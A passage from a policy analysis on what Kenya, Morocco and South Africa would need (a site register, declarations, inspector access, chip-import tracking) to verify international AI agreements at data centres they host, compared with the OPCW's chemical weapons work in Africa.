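None of the three countries appears to have a general AI law in force. In March 2025, Kenya launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, focused on infrastructure, data and research. Morocco's Digital Morocco 2030 plan, from September 2024, is mostly about online public services, exports and jobs. South Africa's communications department began consulting on a national AI policy in 2024. All three governments want more computing power, but a strategy to attract data centres does not give a government the authority to inspect them.

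The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy has a similar emphasis. The Union's Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024, and it covers 2025 to 2030. It encourages governments to write national strategies, build infrastructure, train people and guard against harm, but it is not binding and does not create an inspectorate. A binding treaty would take longer. The Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data took nine years to collect the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

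Morocco brought officials together to discuss AI and arms control at the OPCW's October 2024 conference in Rabat, but they did not discuss how to check AI itself.

### Conditions from the countries that supply the chips

For now, foreign governments may have more influence over these sites than the host states' regulators do. Nvidia is an American company, and US rules of October 2023 required a licence to send its most advanced chips to several dozen countries, including Egypt and Libya but not Kenya, Morocco or South Africa.

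In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and limited most countries, including these three, to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips over two to three years. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Cassava's 40,000 GPUs would have fitted under the cap even if all of them were in one country, but the full Nexus and Olkaria projects would not have.

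An American scheme from September 2024 looks more like verification. A data centre abroad can apply for approval as a trusted buyer, which lets it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return it has to disclose its customers, report regularly and accept visits by US officials. The scheme includes three of the four steps in a basic inspection system, but the information goes to the US government, and the host government's main role is to allow the visits.

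The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add a technical check by requiring a way to locate exported chips. This could show that a GPU bought for Cape Town was somewhere else. It would not provide information about customers who rent the chip over the internet, and the 2023 licensing rules mostly did not cover such rentals either.

The Olkaria project shows that a host state may have little say in setting these conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. Kenya was not a party to these assurances, although the companies announced their plan to build there a month later.

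## Applying the programme's record to AI verification in African host states

No international agreement on AI appears to require verification yet. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but such a channel would not give anyone the right to enter a data centre. In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no means of checking compliance with that agreement.

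The Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights that states outside Europe can join, but it is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, none of them African, and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention would rely on each party's own oversight and reports, without international inspectors. Delegations from 163 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a summary of the discussion.

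A host state's duties are therefore hypothetical, and the best guide to them is a small body of research, much of it about the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods those two countries could use and concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### What a host state might have to do

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They argue that an agreement would need to include every state that hosts that many chips, because a state outside it could misuse its chips or rent them to a member that wanted to cheat.

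In practice, a host state might have five duties:

1. Register large sites. Owners would report where their chips are, how many they have and of what type.
2. Collect declarations. Owners and large customers would report what they used the chips for.
3. Give inspectors legal access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start at once to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they review need years of research first.
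4. Track chip imports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers record every transfer.
5. Protect company secrets. A developer's most valuable asset is often its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief can copy them. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to run their tests inside protected hardware that releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

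How much work this involves depends on the threshold. Cape Town's roughly 2,000 GPUs might just count as "thousands", but Baker and colleagues add that governments could limit verification to sites with hundreds of thousands of chips. That would cover only the largest African plans, such as Nexus at its full size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much lower limit of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to register their chips and would have to give 14 days' notice of transfers.

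### How inspectors could check a declaration

Some of the checking is arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a site's operator shows that the site has too little unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run.

A site that runs 2,000 H200 chips for 90 days uses 2,000 × 24 × 90 = 4.32 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, each chip-hour provides about 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

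| Size of training run (operations) | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 161% |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | 16% |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 0.16% |

The site could not complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. If an agreement banned runs above 10^24, as the draft treaty would, inspectors would have to account for at least 84% of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. Good records and spot checks might be enough for that. But the draft treaty also requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and the whole site could perform 10^22 operations in under four hours. Inspectors would not catch a run that short through quarterly paperwork. Enforcing the approval rule would therefore require something like the continuous physical access that the draft treaty gives inspectors at first.

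A developer could also spread a run over several quarters or several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. As with chemical imports, somebody has to add up the figures, which for AI may come from sites in different countries.

### Matching the duties to the OPCW's work

| Duty | Closest OPCW case | What carries over | What does not |
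|---|---|---|---|
| Register large sites | National authority staff | One office needs the legal power to ask, and records that survive staff changes | The list may have three names on it, so finding the companies is easier |
| Collect declarations | National authority staff | Fixed deadlines, and letters about figures that do not match | A yearly report is too slow, and a ministry should not hold the most sensitive data |
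| Give inspectors access | Implementing laws | Rights of entry, escorts and penalties all need a legal basis | Inspectors might stay for months instead of 24 hours |
| Track chip imports | Customs officers | Comparing the importer's figures with the exporter's | Chips stay in use for years, and customers abroad can use them without moving them |
| Protect company secrets | Laboratories | Trusted specialists analyse the evidence and release only what is necessary | A finished computation leaves no residue to sample |

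Customs is probably the closest parallel. Tariff codes are too vague for both chemicals and AI chips, and the best remedy for both is a second record from the seller. That record should be better for chips, because a few companies design most of the advanced ones and each chip can carry its own serial number.

The comparison is weakest for laboratories. Soil can still contain thiodiglycol long after a mustard gas attack, and the attacker cannot easily remove it. An AI training run leaves logs, but the operator controls them and could alter them, so inspectors would have to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results, or rely on sensors and chip features that they had secured beforehand.

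### Which differences help and which do not

Finding AI hardware should be easier than finding chemicals. Scheduled chemicals arrive in ordinary containers for many small buyers, while an inspector could probably visit every large AI site in Kenya within a week. The sites need a lot of electricity, and none of the three countries makes advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

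An AI office would also get more practice than most African national authorities, which may go years without preparing a full declaration or meeting an inspector. A host state has a working data centre by definition, and the office's staff could visit it every month.

Data centres also interest ministers more than the Convention does. A minister who wants a billion-dollar investment will notice if a missing law delays it. This interest could speed up legislation, but it could also make the government reluctant to upset the investor.

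Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A chemical plant usually needs new equipment or at least a shutdown to change products, but a customer can switch chips from running a finished model to training a new one within minutes. The customer, the contracts, the logs and the engineers who understand them may be in another country. The rules would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

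Dependence on imported chips helps whoever controls the supply, rather than the host state. The American government can withhold chips from a site that breaks its conditions. A host state such as Kenya can't do that, but it can withhold land, permits and electricity.

### Could international inspectors and operators do it alone?

There is a good case for asking very little of host states. Specialists in AI hardware are scarce, and one international team could cover all of Africa's large data centres. Their operators already hold the records. A government that profits from a data centre may also inspect it less strictly than outsiders would. Some researchers propose chips that report their own location, which would need no help from local officials.

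According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law on frontier AI relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. But California has courts and agencies that can act against a company that lies, whereas an international inspector in Casablanca or Mombasa has only the powers that national law gives them.

The Convention has the same limitation. The treaty gives OPCW inspectors the right to enter a declared plant, but the state has to make the company admit them, and national authority staff escort them inside. If the company shreds its records, only a national prosecutor can charge it. An AI agreement could give inspectors similar rights, but a host state could not honour them without a national law requiring companies to comply.

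Baker and colleagues give another reason for host states to want some capacity of their own. They suggest that a host government could reasonably be expected to spot a violation on its territory sooner than an international inspector. If it failed to report one, others might conclude that it was complicit. A government that cannot inspect a data centre could then be suspected over a violation it knew nothing about.

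A host state probably needs a law, a small office and reliable import records, and can leave the analysis of models and code to others. This is a much smaller task than building a national AI safety institute.

### Five proposals, tested against the OPCW's experience

Ideally, a law on access would be in place before a site opens, while the owner still needs permits and the government can insist on access. The record on chemical weapons laws suggests that the law will often come too late. Kenya has been working on a chemical weapons law since at least 2007, whereas a company can build a data centre in two or three years. A strict rule of "no law, no data centre" would either block investment for a long time or be waived for the first large project.

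A more realistic version would put the right of entry into each site's permit or investment contract, then replace that provision with a law. The contract would bind the owner, but it could not create criminal penalties or bind every customer. The law should leave the thresholds to regulations that a minister can change. Few African chemical weapons laws are known to be up to date with Schedule 1, and AI thresholds will probably change more often than that schedule.

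Donors may want to tie their assistance to outcomes. The OPCW sets targets but does not appear to make its help depend on meeting them, so its record cannot show whether conditions would work. Conditions could easily do harm by cutting off the governments that need most help, and they could also reward governments that were about to act anyway. A compromise is to give the first help, such as legal drafting and a survey of sites, without conditions, and to release money for equipment and travel once the office has filed a complete declaration. This condition is fairer than one that depends on a vote in parliament, because the office controls its own declaration.

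The OPCW's preference for training institutions rather than individuals needs some adjustment for AI verification. Training two officers makes little difference in a customs service of thousands, but an AI office might have only five inspectors, so a course could reach all of them. Turnover would still be a problem, possibly a worse one, because the companies they inspect could offer much higher salaries. The office should therefore have permanent posts, written inspection procedures and at least two people who can do each job. In customs, training the unit that screens high-value imports makes more sense than teaching every recruit about AI servers.

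The evidence for pairing authorities for several years is mixed. Kenya's exchange with India produced no visible change in Kenya's declarations, while Morocco's police laboratory did much better in tests after it was twinned with an American one. The Moroccan pairing may have gone better because the partners were practising a task with a clear result. Pairing would be harder for AI because no authority has experience of inspecting data centres under a treaty. A host state might learn more at first from its own nuclear regulator, which knows about access, escorts and confidential records. In Kenya, that regulator already houses the national authority for chemical weapons.

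The proposal to concentrate technical analysis in a few places has the best support. Even with strong government backing, Algeria's institute took ten years to gain OPCW designation and kept it for less than two. Few African states could justify a similar effort to analyse AI training runs. Other countries are already interested in the role. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, for instance, argues that Australia should provide AI verification.

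A regional centre could serve several African host states, but it could not use Cassava's computers to check Cassava's own customers. A second centre should also repeat important analyses, just as the OPCW relies on matching results from different laboratories.

### Objections African governments could raise

Sovereignty is the most obvious objection. Foreign inspectors would enter private buildings, possibly for months, and look at systems that may hold citizens' data. Kenya, Morocco and South Africa have accepted inspections in principle as members of both the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but continuous access to a commercial site is more than most of them have had to allow.

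African governments are already losing some control to the countries that supply the chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. An African operator might have to turn away Chinese customers under a rule that its government had no part in writing. A national access law would at least give the host government its own right to information, and an agreed system of inspections might replace some of the American conditions. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could make broad export bans less necessary.

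A register of sites would also create a security risk. Data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A leaked register would give them a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence can reduce the danger. That is less reassuring for a host state with no comparable means of deterring an attack.

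The second objection is cost. In its third phase, the OPCW's Africa Programme cost about €11,000 a year for each participating state, which would probably not pay for one experienced AI engineer. Most African governments have more urgent uses for the money. But only host states would need an inspection office, and they could charge the operators for it, as many countries do with nuclear and telecoms regulation.

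The complaint that others write the rules is the hardest to answer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council could admit other powerful states, but the plan keeps the number small so that the rules are easy to change. African states hold nine of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. They would have good reason to reject an AI agreement that gave them duties without giving them a vote.

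African states have shown that they want a say in AI governance. More than half of the written suggestions to the UN's Global Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and participants repeatedly raised the need for better capacity and infrastructure. Article XI of the Convention, on peaceful exchange, addresses developing countries' concern about access to technology. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a similar benefit. African governments could ask for a guaranteed amount of computing time in return for hosting inspections.

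A government could also decide to wait, since no agreement exists and there may never be one. That is reasonable for a state without large sites. A state that is about to approve a large site has more to lose by waiting, because a right of entry will be harder to add once the contract is signed. A register and accurate import figures would also help the state plan electricity supplies and protect important computer systems, even if there is never a treaty.

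### An illustrative three-year plan

This plan is for an imaginary host state, and all its targets are invented. The state has one small AI site with 400 GPUs and is about to approve a 20 MW site with 8,000 GPUs, due to open in 18 months. It has no international duty to inspect either site.

| Date | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No register, no right of entry and no trained inspectors; import figures do not separate AI servers from laptops | Published review by an outside auditor |
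| End of year 1 | Both sites on a register; right of entry in the new site's permit; bill in parliament; five permanent posts in the budget | Register, permit, bill and budget |
| End of year 2 | Law in force; two quarterly declarations from each site; chip counts within 1% of the sellers' delivery records | Official gazette and a comparison of the records |
| End of year 3 | Staff inspect both sites without foreign colleagues in charge and pass a blind test | Examiners' report |

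Courses and visits do not appear in the table because they are outputs. The plan would still need them, along with a partner authority for all three years.

Operators could pay for the office. At Cassava's planned cost of about $47,000 per GPU, including buildings, the larger site would cost about $376 million. A yearly fee of 0.1% of that would raise $376,000, which might cover five inspectors and their travel.

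The law is the part most likely to be late, for the same reasons the chemical weapons laws were. If parliament has not passed it when the new site opens, the office can use the right of entry in the permit. Donors would keep supporting the register and the comparison of import records, but would withhold money for more advanced inspections until there were penalties for refusing entry.

The blind test borrows from the OPCW's proficiency tests for laboratories. Suppose the larger site has two halls with 500 servers each. Outside examiners arrange with the operator to leave 20 servers off one hall's declaration and to declare the other hall correctly. The inspectors know that a test will take place, but not which hall has the error or how large it is. They have 30 days to find the error.

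They do not need to examine every server. If they pick 50 servers at random from the hall with the error and compare their serial numbers with the declaration, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the missing 20. With 100 servers, the chance rises to 99%.

The office passes if it finds the error and accepts the correct declaration. It fails if it accuses the operator of leaving servers off the correct declaration, just as a laboratory fails for reporting a false positive. At least one inspector must have joined after the first round of training, to show that the office can pass on its skills. The test covers only whether the office can find undeclared machines, because an outside centre would analyse what they compute.

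The examiners would repeat the test with a different error a year after the plan ends, because a single pass would not show that the result lasts.
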